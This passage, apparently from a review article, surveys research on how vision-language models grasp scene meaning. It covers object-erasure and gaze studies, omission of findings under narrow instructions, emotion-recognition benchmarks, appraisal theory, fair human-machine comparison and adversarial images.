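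Erasing a large object tended to change both people's and models' descriptions more than erasing a small one, and the effect was stronger in the models. Compared with people's descriptions, the models' also depended more on objects that were near the centre or had high contrast, and less on whether the erased object was a person.

Of the four attributes, size seems to matter most. Models with a more exaggerated sensitivity to size tended to match people's choice of key object less often (a correlation of −0.61). The correlations for centrality, contrast and people were weaker and could easily have arisen by chance. With only 19 models and four attributes, the result for size is suggestive but not conclusive. If it is right, a model describing the hospital photograph would be more likely to focus on the man and the bed than on the pair of spectacles that suggests why he is there.

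The researchers suggest that the bias comes from the training data. The main subject of a photograph is usually large and central, and web captions mostly mention large things. The study did not test this explanation.

The finding about people also has more than one possible explanation. Erasing a person might have little effect on a model's description because the model mentions people less often than a human viewer does, or because it describes people who are no longer in the picture.

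A low score can result from good reasoning. One photograph shows a large white bird and a fishing rod. People relied on the rod to interpret the scene, and when it was erased, some described the "fishing equipment" as "a bunch of trash". All 19 models had a different key object from people. Models can often infer a missing object from the things around it. A model that still recognises a fishing spot without the rod has understood the scene better than those viewers, yet it is counted as disagreeing with them. In other cases, models hallucinated the erased object, describing it as if it were still there. The scores do not distinguish inference from hallucination, so someone would have to read the descriptions and check each claim against the picture.

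The same study shows that self-attention can be a misleading guide to what matters. For a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the researchers made maps from its self-attention weights and from two related methods, then ranked the objects by their highest value on each map. All three rankings tended to reverse the ranking from object removal. The ranking from the plain self-attention weights put about two-thirds of object pairs in the opposite order. The maps changed with every word the model wrote, and the researchers combined them by keeping the highest value at each point, so another way of combining them might work better. Even so, a bright spot on such a map is poor evidence that a model's description depends on what is at that spot.

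### Predicting human gaze from a model's descriptions

If models and people usually depend on the same object, a model's descriptions should help predict where people look. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called AUTO-SUM. It uses the same steps of erasing, describing and comparing, but a model writes all the descriptions. One version used GPT-5.4 and another used Ovis2, an open model. Neither was trained on eye movements.

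For each photograph, the researchers measured how long people had looked at the object that AUTO-SUM ranked highest. They used the 36 pictures from Murlidaran and Eckstein's experiment and 40 others that 6,720 museum visitors, aged 5 to 72, had viewed without a task. In both sets, people looked at AUTO-SUM's top-ranked objects for about as long as at those of DeepGaze IIE, a network trained on human gaze. People spent less time looking at the top-ranked objects of low-level saliency models.

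The minimal pairs were a harder test. People looked at different things in the two pictures of each pair, so the two gaze maps had little in common. A method that responds to meaning should also produce two rather different maps.

| Map | Median correlation between the two pictures of a pair |
|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.25 |
| AUTO-SUM, two versions | 0.50 and 0.55 |
| DeepMeaning | 0.76 |
| GBVS | 0.90 |
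| DeepGaze IIE | 0.95 |

DeepGaze IIE can predict gaze well in general, but its predictions hardly change when a small alteration changes the meaning of a scene. AUTO-SUM's maps changed much more, though still less than people's gaze. Its success suggests that GPT-5.4's descriptions depend on many of the things people look at to understand a scene. It doesn't mean that the model looks around a picture as a person does, because the model receives the whole picture each time.

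Wen and colleagues describe two weaknesses of erasing objects, which also affect the human scores. Erasing the cake from a photograph of a birthday party leaves the candles and party hats, so people still describe a party and the cake seems unimportant. The same would happen with the candles or the hats. Erasing a table can leave plates floating in the air, and the description then changes because the picture looks strange, even if the table was irrelevant. Erasing related objects together would reduce both problems.

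### Gorillas and lung nodules

People focused on a task can also fail to notice something in plain view, which is called inattentional blindness. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reviews the best-known experiments. In one, about half of the people counting passes in a basketball video failed to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In a later experiment, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The experimenters had added a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla to one scan, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it.

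Expectations about size can also make people miss things. *Revealing the Gap* cites a 2017 experiment by Eckstein and colleagues in which people often missed giant targets in scenes, while deep neural networks did not. This is probably because people search for objects of a plausible size. Someone looking for a toothbrush can normally ignore anything as long as the bath, so they may miss a giant toothbrush. A network that takes less account of plausible size has an advantage when the target is an unusual size.

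Shin asked whether a narrow task makes models omit things too. The main experiment gave four models written descriptions, rather than pictures, of 64 invented radiology cases. Each case mentioned a lung nodule and a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models received each case with different instructions, and the table shows how often they reported the dangerous finding.

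| Model | Asked for all significant findings | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% |

When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, no model reported the dangerous finding in any case. In 36 similar driving cases, the models omitted hazards less often.

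In a second experiment, which did use pictures, Shin added a small yellow star or a translucent disc to 12 chest images, making 48 versions, and asked the models to count the pairs of ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned the added object, while the two Claude models mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of pictures.

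The image set was small and partly flawed. Two of the 12 images were duplicates of others, and two were an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment rather than X-rays. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the comparisons. A more important limitation is that the study used a yellow star rather than a medical finding. Shin ran a pilot with real abnormalities and found similar omissions, but the language models used to grade the answers gave conflicting grades too often for the figures to be reliable.

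More capable models did not always do better. On 24 of the written cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding at most 9% of the time under the narrow instructions. GPT-5 never did, though many of its answers were empty, leaving only nine usable comparisons for the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases. When told not to mention any such finding and that doing so would count as a failure, Opus 4.8 still reported it in 96% of cases. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, but their differences suggest that training can largely prevent the omission.

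The models were following instructions when they missed the finding, but Shin sees this as how the effect comes about, not as a rival explanation for it. People in the gorilla experiments were also following instructions, and they missed the gorilla because they were told to count passes. The models' responses to the open instruction show that they were able to report the finding.

This reply doesn't work for the instruction to report only the nodule, since people counting passes are not told to leave out anything else they see. It is more convincing for the nodule work-up and the rib count, where the models were free to mention other things. But the models still differ from people in an important way. People who miss the gorilla say afterwards that they did not see it, whereas Shin's models were given the dangerous finding in words, and some may have left it out only because the user had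 not asked about it. Shin also attributes the omissions to what the models report, not to a limit on what they can process. In one test, models asked a single question about the nodule gave very short answers that almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, the answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the finding in 88% of cases, though the OpenAI models still never did.

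Failing to mention a collapsed lung can harm a patient about as much as failing to notice it, but the omission is easy to fix if the model can report the finding when given a different instruction. Shin gave a second model each case along with GPT-4o mini's narrow report and asked it to flag any critical omission. The second model flagged the dangerous finding in all 24 cases and raised three false alerts in 24 comparison cases that had no such finding.

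## Can networks tell what a scene means emotionally?

Vision-language models now predict quite accurately how pleasant or unpleasant the average viewer will find a picture, but they are much worse at predicting how strongly it will stir people. They also have trouble identifying depicted emotions. In a November 2026 test on video clips, many with damaged faces or missing sound, the best of seven models named the right feeling less than half the time.

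### Why a face is not enough

Many emotion-recognition programs start from the face, on the assumption that people scowl when angry and smile when happy. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption across anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It cites a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 people, in which the expected expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional events. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and measures of the emotion was 0.32. Faces therefore carry some information about what people feel, but not enough to identify the emotion.

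Most of these studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, which matters just as much for a program's accuracy. Suppose a person is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 20 of those 100. She also scowls in 45 (5%) of the other 900, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. A program that took every scowl for anger would be right about 20 of the 65 scowls, or 31%, and would miss 80 of the 100 angry moments.

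People match the expected facial expressions more closely when asked to pose them, so a network trained on posed photographs may learn a convention that people rarely follow in daily life. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes an analysis in which even actors used different expressions for the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably correspond to one emotion.

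Poor measures of emotion may partly explain the weak link between emotions and facial expressions, since researchers have to rely on what people report or on their own assumptions about what a snake or an insult makes people feel. But Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 55 judo fighters who had just won. Only eight smiled with the crinkled eyes that supposedly mark real joy, and all eight did so while interacting with other people.

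Viewers must therefore get much of their information from elsewhere in the scene. The best-known demonstration is the Kuleshov effect. Around 1920 the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov combined one shot of an actor's blank face with shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman in a coffin and a little girl playing. Audiences reportedly saw pensiveness, deep sorrow and happiness in the same face, as Olague, Olague and colleagues, in *Less is More*, recount. The film is lost, and later experiments have had mixed results:

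| Experiment | What viewers saw | Effect on the neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Mullennix, Barber and Cory (2019), in *An examination of the Kuleshov effect using still photographs* | a still photograph, then a photograph of a face | more "happy" labels after pleasant pictures, more "sad" or "fearful" ones after unpleasant pictures |
| Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reexamining the Kuleshov effect* | specially shot film in which the actor seems to look at the scene | more positive ratings with happy scenes, more negative ones with frightening scenes |
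| Szaszkó and Loebus (2026), in *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* | a photograph, then a video of a face looking straight at the viewer | a tiny change in valence, none in the emotion label |

In the experiment by Szaszkó and Loebus, 32 students rated the faces 3.98 out of 7 after positive pictures and 3.87 after negative ones. The researchers suggest that context has more effect when viewers think the person is reacting to it. That would explain why their result differs from that of the film experiment, but not the result of Mullennix and colleagues, whose photographs also had no explicit connection with the faces. If the suggestion is right, a network has to work out what the person is responding to, as well as describe the face and the surroundings.

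### Adding the scene to the face

In 2017 Ronak Kosti and colleagues introduced EMOTIC, a collection of photographs of people in everyday settings. Annotators gave each person one or more of 26 emotion labels, as well as scores for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person seems). Networks recognised these emotions better when they received images of both the person and the whole scene.

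Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) built a modern version of this design in *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*. One network processes a crop of the person, and another, previously trained to match pictures with text, processes the full photograph. A few further layers combine the two results and score each emotion. The system's mean average precision was 34.5%. To calculate this, the researchers rank everyone in the test by the system's score for each emotion. A ranking that puts everyone with that label at the top earns 100%, and a random ranking earns roughly the percentage of people who have the label.

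The system scored 88.5% for engagement and 80.3% for happiness, but 10.4% for fear and 3.7% for embarrassment. Rare labels have a much lower baseline, so these figures exaggerate how much harder fear is to recognise than happiness.

Abbas and colleagues also describe a likely shortcut, in which a network learns to associate hospitals with sadness and playgrounds with happiness, whatever the person in the picture is feeling. Such a network would be right about the man alone beside the hospital bed but wrong once his wife is standing in the doorway. The researchers tried simplified versions of two methods for removing this kind of bias, and neither raised the score. The network may still have been using the shortcut, because the shortcut would also help on the test if hospitals usually go with sadness in the test images.

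A system can also have information from both the face and the context but weigh it badly. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini, a small vision-language model, combines the two. The model's valence estimates correlated with the correct values at 0.58, and at 0.68 when the prompt also took into account the salience of the facial expression.

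Philip Kragel and colleagues studied evoked emotion instead. In 2019 they presented EmoNet, a version of the object classifier AlexNet retrained to sort pictures into 20 categories of emotion, based on what viewers reported feeling. Features learned for naming objects were useful for this task too, which makes sense, since a snake or a cake gives some indication of how a viewer will feel. But the two hospital photographs contain almost the same objects, so a classifier of this kind would probably give both the same label.

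Researchers can easily confuse the emotion a picture evokes in viewers with the emotion of the people in it. Olague and colleagues tried to reproduce the Kuleshov effect in a computer. They trained networks to predict viewers' valence and arousal ratings for a picture, converted the prediction into one of seven expressions, and assigned that expression to a person with a neutral face. The method in effect equates the person's emotion with the viewer's, but a photograph of an operation might disgust a viewer while the surgeon in it is calm.

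### Predicting what viewers feel

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on the emotions that pictures evoke in people. It used three sets of pictures that psychologists use in experiments on emotion. IAPS and NAPS contain photographs, and LAI-GAI contains AI-generated pictures. For each picture, between 39 and 70 people had already rated how strongly they felt each emotion.

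In the first task, the models had to name the emotion with the highest average rating. The researchers scored each emotion with F1, the F-score used earlier for captions, applied here to labels. For fear, F1 is twice the number of correct "fear" answers, divided by the number of "fear" answers plus the number of fear pictures.

The weighted F1 averages the results for all the emotions, counting each emotion in proportion to its number of pictures. This calls for a check, because the sets are very uneven. In IAPS, happiness is the top emotion for 372 of 692 pictures. A program that always answered "happiness" would be right in 372 of its 692 answers. Its F1 for happiness would be 2 × 372 / (692 + 372), or 69.9%, and its F1 for every other emotion would be zero. The weighted F1 is then:

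(372/692) × 69.9% = 37.6%

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all three sets.

| Picture set | Pictures | Emotions to choose from | Best model | Weakest model | Always the commonest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 692 | 6 | 68.5% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| NAPS | 504 | 6 | 84.2% | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| LAI-GAI | 480 | 12 | 74.8% | 35.5% | 14.9% |

The weakest model, LLaVA-Vicuna, did no better on IAPS than a program that ignores the pictures and always answers "happiness", although the model had some success with each of the other emotions. The best models did far better than the program on all three sets.

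Anger and surprise had the lowest scores on the two sets of photographs, with an average F1 of about 12%. There is very little evidence about anger because it is the top emotion for only 22 pictures in IAPS, seven in NAPS and 14 in LAI-GAI. Finding one more of the seven in NAPS would raise the share found by 14 percentage points.

These scores may also understate how well the models understand anger. Gemini 3 Flash never correctly named anger for a picture in IAPS or NAPS. Yet when Nowicki and colleagues asked it to rate how angry each picture would make people, its ratings correlated with people's own ratings at 0.84 on both sets. It missed the few pictures that evoke anger more than any other emotion, but pictures that anger people probably often sadden or disgust them too, and the scoring gives no credit for ranking anger a close second.

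The labels can also be odd. One IAPS picture rated high for surprise shows two nude men. The researchers suspect it got this rating because the setting was unexpected and the list lacked a better term, such as sexual arousal.

For the second task, the researchers had seven of the models rate the pictures 50 times on each scale and compared the average ratings with people's. The last column shows how well the average ratings from two halves of the human group agree.

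| IAPS ratings | Average of seven models | Gemini 3 Flash | Two halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Disgust | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Arousal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Surprise | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

Newer models seem to do better on the difficult scales. On NAPS, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 for surprise and 0.74 for arousal, compared with averages of 0.54 and 0.52. On LAI-GAI, however, it scored only 0.39 for arousal, lower than some much smaller models.

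A correlation shows whether a model puts pictures in the right order and spaces them correctly. It doesn't show whether the ratings themselves are right. Suppose that a model rates the arousal of every picture 1.5 points too high:

| Picture | People's rating | Model's rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Birthday party | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Car crash | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

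A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's ratings and still be wrong for every picture, for example if they are all too high by the same amount. Nowicki and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between the models' ratings and people's. For arousal on the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), it was 2.04 points on the nine-point scale. The models tended to overestimate how intensely people respond.

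Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, found another kind of exaggeration in 17 models, several of them newer. They tested the models on 900 pictures from a fourth collection, OASIS. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.89 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but all 17 models spread their valence ratings too widely. When people's average rating rose by one point, the models' ratings rose by 1.04 to 1.39 points. With a typical rise of 1.2 points, and the middle of the seven-point scale unchanged, a model would give 6.4 to a picture that people rate 6 and 1.6 to one that they rate 2.

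Averaging may partly explain why the models' ratings are more extreme than people's average ratings. If half the viewers rate their fear of a spider 7 and the other half rate it 1, the average is 4, a rating no viewer gave. A model that imitates one typical viewer would give more extreme ratings than the average of a divided group. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

Arousal may be hard for these vision-language models because they had no examples of how people use the scale. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, collected about 120 ratings for each of 1,544 photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces without people. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from the features of CLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with text. On photographs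 not used in training, the model explained 87% of the variation in valence and 81% of the variation in arousal. CLIP's general-purpose features therefore contained the information needed to predict arousal, at least for this narrow range of pictures. The vision-language models had a harder task because their pictures ranged from landscapes to injuries and they received no sample ratings.

### The average viewer and the individual

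Human raters disagree about arousal more than about anything else in these tests. In LAI-GAI, the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.98 for how positive a picture is, but at only 0.69 for arousal. Nowicki and colleagues use such correlations as a ceiling for the models. If anything, this favors the models, because the average of all the raters is less noisy than the average of half of them, so a perfect model could score above 0.69 for arousal.

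Averages also conceal how much individuals differ. If each half contains about 30 people and their correlation is h, a standard formula gives the correlation to expect between two individuals:

h / (30 − 29h)

| LAI-GAI ratings | Two halves of the group | Two individuals |
|---|---|---|
| How positive | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.07 |

These estimates are rough because the formula treats the raters as interchangeable, but the difference is very large. One person's arousal ratings for a set of pictures barely help predict another person's. A model could therefore match the average ratings perfectly and still be wrong about the person using it.

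Nowicki and colleagues tried to improve two models' predictions by adding each rater's age, sex, country and mood to the prompt. The effects were small and inconsistent, and adding the demographic details without the mood often made the predictions worse.

To study age in more detail, Ridoy and colleagues had each of the 17 models rate every picture four times, once with no age given and once each as a young, middle-aged and older adult. They compared the results with ratings from 822 people aged 18 to 74. Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower valence ratings on average as an older adult than as a young one, but the changes mostly did not fall on the pictures that younger and older people rated differently. After the researchers allowed for how pleasant each picture was, the correlation between the models' age differences and people's ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, whereas a perfect model could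 have reached about 0.60.

They made this allowance because pleasantness alone predicts the human age differences with a correlation of 0.90. The older the viewers, the higher they rated pleasant pictures relative to unpleasant ones. A program using only this rule would have done far better than any of the models, whose correlations before the allowance were between −0.11 and 0.20.

The age differences in the models' ratings resembled one another much more than they resembled those in people's ratings, which suggests that the models share a stereotype. This pattern was clearest on 54 pictures that people find pleasant but that the collection marks as sensitive. The models rated these 0.85 points lower on average when answering as older adults than as younger ones, while older participants rated them 0.44 points higher than younger participants did. The models' descriptions also mentioned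 memory and vulnerability more often when they answered as older adults. Only 41 participants were 60 or over, so the exact size of the human difference is uncertain.

### Inferring what someone else feels

To recognize depicted emotion, a model must work out what another person feels, often from incomplete evidence. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents the MIME benchmark, a set of 2,000 video clips, each labelled happy, sad, neutral, angry, disgusted, afraid or surprised. The researchers left some clips complete, and in others they degraded the face slightly or severely, or removed the sound or the picture. The models had to describe the face, body, scene and sound, explain what these suggested, and then name the emotion.

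Another model, Qwen3.5-plus, gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 10, one for perceiving the available clues and one for inferring a feeling from them. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | F1 for naming the emotion | Perceiving clues | Inferring a feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.6% | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 45.3% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 42.6% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
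| GPT-5 mini | 33.5% | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.2% | 5.4 | 4.0 |

All seven models scored higher for perceiving than for inferring, and Jia and colleagues conclude that seeing a scene doesn't guarantee understanding the emotion in it. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be true. The gap is between 1.3 and 1.5 points for every model, good or bad, as one would expect if the judge simply marked inferences more strictly. The judge is also one of the models tested, and it gave itself the highest marks on both scales. However, three experts who checked 173 examples agreed closely with its scores. In the test by Guo and colleagues, which included questions about intentions, missed or misjudged visual details caused more errors than faulty inferences did.

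The comparison between complete and damaged clips has a similar problem. When the sound was missing, all seven models were more accurate with severely degraded faces than with slightly degraded ones. Removing information is unlikely to have helped them, so the clips with severely degraded faces were probably easier. The results do show that models can identify some emotions without a clear face. Gemini 3.1 Flash correctly labeled 48% of clips that had a severely degraded face and no sound, while guessing among the seven labels would be correct about 14% of the time.

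Most of the models were small or fast versions rather than the strongest available in late 2026. The benchmark has no human score, so it is unclear how many of these clips a person would get right.

### What an event means for someone's goals

According to appraisal theory, an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, for instance whether it helps or harms what she wants and whether she can do anything about it. The same football result delights one crowd and depresses the other because they wanted different things. On this account, a model has to infer these evaluations to tell what a scene means emotionally.

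Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface to Depth*, use six dimensions of appraisal. Applied to the man beside the hospital bed, they show how much a woman in the doorway changes:

| Dimension | Man alone | Woman in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence: does the event fit what he wants? | No. He wanted her to recover. | Yes. She has recovered enough to leave. |
| Coping potential: can he manage the situation? | He cannot undo her death. | He can look after her at home. |
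| Accountability: who is responsible? | Perhaps nobody, or he may blame the hospital. | Perhaps the staff, and he may be grateful. |
| Future expectancy: what does he expect next? | Going home by himself | Going home with her |
| Arousal: how activated is he? | Low if he is numb, high if he is in shock | Lower than while he was worried |
| Action tendency: what does he feel like doing? | Staying where he is | Getting up and giving her the glasses |

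These entries are guesses of the kind a viewer makes. They also explain why the man's emotion could differ while his face stays the same. If he blamed the hospital for his wife's death, he might be angry as well as sad. A model that recognises only "man, bed, hospital" has no basis for any of these entries, because they all depend on what he wanted. The presence of a person in a scene also affects vision-language models' descriptions less than it affects people's, and appraisal has to start from a person.

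To test appraisal, Li and colleagues took video clips with speech and had a model describe each one without mentioning emotions, then explain it along the six dimensions. Volunteers and experts corrected the results, and some became the reference answers for a benchmark. The researchers gave the clips to other models, turned their explanations into embeddings and calculated their cosine similarity to the reference answers. The appraisal score is the average similarity over the six dimensions, multiplied by 100.

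| Model | Sound included? | Appraisal score | Emotion named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | no | 56.3 | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | no | 49.5 | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | yes | 46.1 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | yes | 36.3 | 59.1% |
| VideoChat-Flash | no | 2.7 | 55.4% |
| CogEmo-MoE | yes | 70.6 | 71.4% |

Naming an emotion and explaining it appear to be different skills. GPT-5.2 gave much better explanations than VideoChat-Flash but named the emotion correctly less often. Neither model received the sound. A model can thus choose the right label without explaining well why the person feels that way, perhaps by relying on a stock situation or, if it has sound, a tone of voice. However, a missing explanation scores zero, so VideoChat-Flash's explanation score of 2.7 may be low only because it rarely gave an explanation.

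CogEmo-MoE, the researchers' own small model, scored highest on both measures. It had an unfair advantage on the appraisal score because training on about 38,500 examples made by the same process as the reference answers had taught it the six headings and the expected phrasing. Its lead in naming emotions is more informative, but that lead also depended on sound. Without sound, the model was right 62.7% of the time, still ahead of the other models that received no sound.

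As with captions, embeddings can be similar even when the meanings differ, for example between going home "with her" and "without her". A more direct test would be to ask a model for all six appraisals of both hospital photographs and check which ones differ.

### Does a system need something at stake?

Some researchers think prediction, however accurate, is the wrong standard. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that feelings come from the need to stay alive. A living body has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, and its feelings reflect how well it is doing. Events matter to it because they can help or harm it. Man and Damasio proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that they would have to protect, so that events could matter to them. On this view, a model that describes the man's grief has nothing at stake and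 is reproducing what people have written about loss.

The opposing view is that a system grasps emotional significance if it can predict how people will respond to new scenes and explain why. A young doctor who has never been bereaved can recognise that the man is grieving and know how to speak to him. A defender of Man and Damasio could reply that the doctor has at least lost other things and fears losing more.

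The evidence is mixed on whether a system with nothing at stake will make worse predictions about people's emotional responses. The results for valence suggest otherwise, because models without bodies or needs order pictures by pleasantness almost as people do. The results for arousal, which is partly a bodily state, seem to support the claim. But people also disagree a great deal about arousal, and CLIP's features, which also come from a network without a body, predicted it well for built spaces. The models' mistakes about older viewers are harder to interpret, because young people don't share an older person's situation either, and the study did not ask them to predict older people's ratings.

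The other claim is that even a network that predicted human ratings perfectly would not grasp a scene's emotional meaning, because grasping it partly means caring about it. No correlation with those ratings could refute this, because the claim is about what the word "grasp" should mean. People who accept it can also accept every result above.

Research on the models' internal activity bears on both claims to some extent. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in three models as they processed stories, faces and scenes associated with six emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activity, subtracted the average for all six, and cleaned the result further to get a list of numbers, or vector.

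The researchers then added these emotion vectors to a model's activity while it processed photographs of faces. This changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of pictures on average, but its answer about gender for only 2%. Vectors from written stories worked about as well as vectors from pictures. Removing the emotion vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random vectors. So the models have internal representations of emotions that apply to both text and pictures, and they use these representations when they interpret a face.

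Adding the anger or fear vector also made the model more likely to judge a picture dangerous, while adding the happiness vector made the model more likely to judge it safe. This is a simple form of emotional significance, because it links an emotion to what the situation might do to someone. The result supports the view that models do more than attach emotion words to pictures. It doesn't show that they feel anything, and Man and Damasio's objection still applies, because nothing in the photographs could harm the model.

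## What can be inferred from comparing human and machine errors?

An image classifier once labelled an overturned school bus on a snowy road "snowplow". People don't make that mistake, but this doesn't prove that the network lacks an ability people have, such as knowing what a bus is, because a system may have an ability and fail to show it in a particular test. Much of the evidence that networks miss the meaning of scenes relies on inferring a missing ability from errors like this one. People's scores may also depend as much on how they took the test as on what they can do.

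### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does when tested (its performance). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has just slipped, whereas someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

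Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to work out whether a failure reflects a lack of understanding or some other limitation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Experimenters who tracked infants' gaze instead found that they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

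Firestone recommends comparing people and networks by giving networks human limits, giving people a network's limits, or fitting the test to each. An experiment by Shimon Ullman and colleagues shows why the fit matters. They cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The share of people who were right fell by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest crop that people recognised and a slightly smaller one. Networks' accuracy on the same crops fell by only 14 percentage points, and Ullman's group concluded that networks lack features critical to human recognition.

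But those crops were at the limit of what people, rather than a network, could recognise. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the search using a BagNet's answers to choose the crops. The network's probability for the correct label then fell by 0.99. People and the network needed different parts of the picture, but both failed abruptly without them.

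Firestone thought that one failure remained even in a fair comparison. Nine networks had scored at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Yet Funke and colleagues got high accuracy with only 28,000 examples from ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. With 1,000 examples, it still did worse on these problems than on problems about position. People come to the task after a lifetime of seeing, so the number of examples they need is not a fair measure of how hard the task is to learn.

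### Conditions for a fair comparison

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks:

| Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Isolate the property of interest | If two systems differ in design, size and training, any of these could explain a difference in their errors. |
| Match the test conditions | A time limit affects people but has no direct equivalent in most networks. |
| Consider other ways to reach the answer | A network can identify an elephant by its shape or by its skin. |
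| Test the explanation on other tasks | A method that helps with blurred pictures may not help with deliberately altered ones. |
| Resist human bias | People see fear or aggression in toy vehicles that follow very simple rules. |

The checks apply to successes too. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline or only open lines. It scored 99.95%, compared with 88% for people, but did little better than guessing when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines, which suggests that it had not learned what "closed" means. A BagNet, which cannot follow an outline across the picture, scored close to 90% on the original task, mainly by detecting the loose ends of short lines.

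Extra demands in a test can also hide an ability, according to work cited in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. This may be why the vision-language models could explain what wind does to a beach umbrella but could not write the explanation as a chain with arrows. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against the opposite mistake, which he calls "anthropofabulation", of comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do.

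### Pictures altered to fool a network

The best-known evidence that networks see nothing meaningful comes from adversarial images, which are pictures designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet to label a series of different pictures "ostrich", though the altered pictures looked almost exactly like the originals. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

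Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that the score for "ostrich" were just a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a picture, and that every weight were either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising each number with a positive weight by 0.005, and lowering each of the others by 0.005, would raise the score by:

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 7.5

After softmax, this would make the odds of "ostrich" about 1,800 times higher relative to any label whose score stayed the same. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02 (√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005).

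Szegedy and colleagues found that about half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Much smaller changes, designed for a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, from 2% to 87% of the time depending on the pair of networks, so the errors were not just due to one network's particular weights.

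These results show that a network can respond to something people don't notice, but not that the difference lies in understanding, because some of the changes are too small for a monitor to display, so people had no chance of seeing them. Firestone describes an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. A cat altered this way gained features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw it briefly were more likely to call it a dog. The effect was small, reducing human accuracy by less than ten percentage points. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reports an influence on people.

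### Can people guess the network's label?

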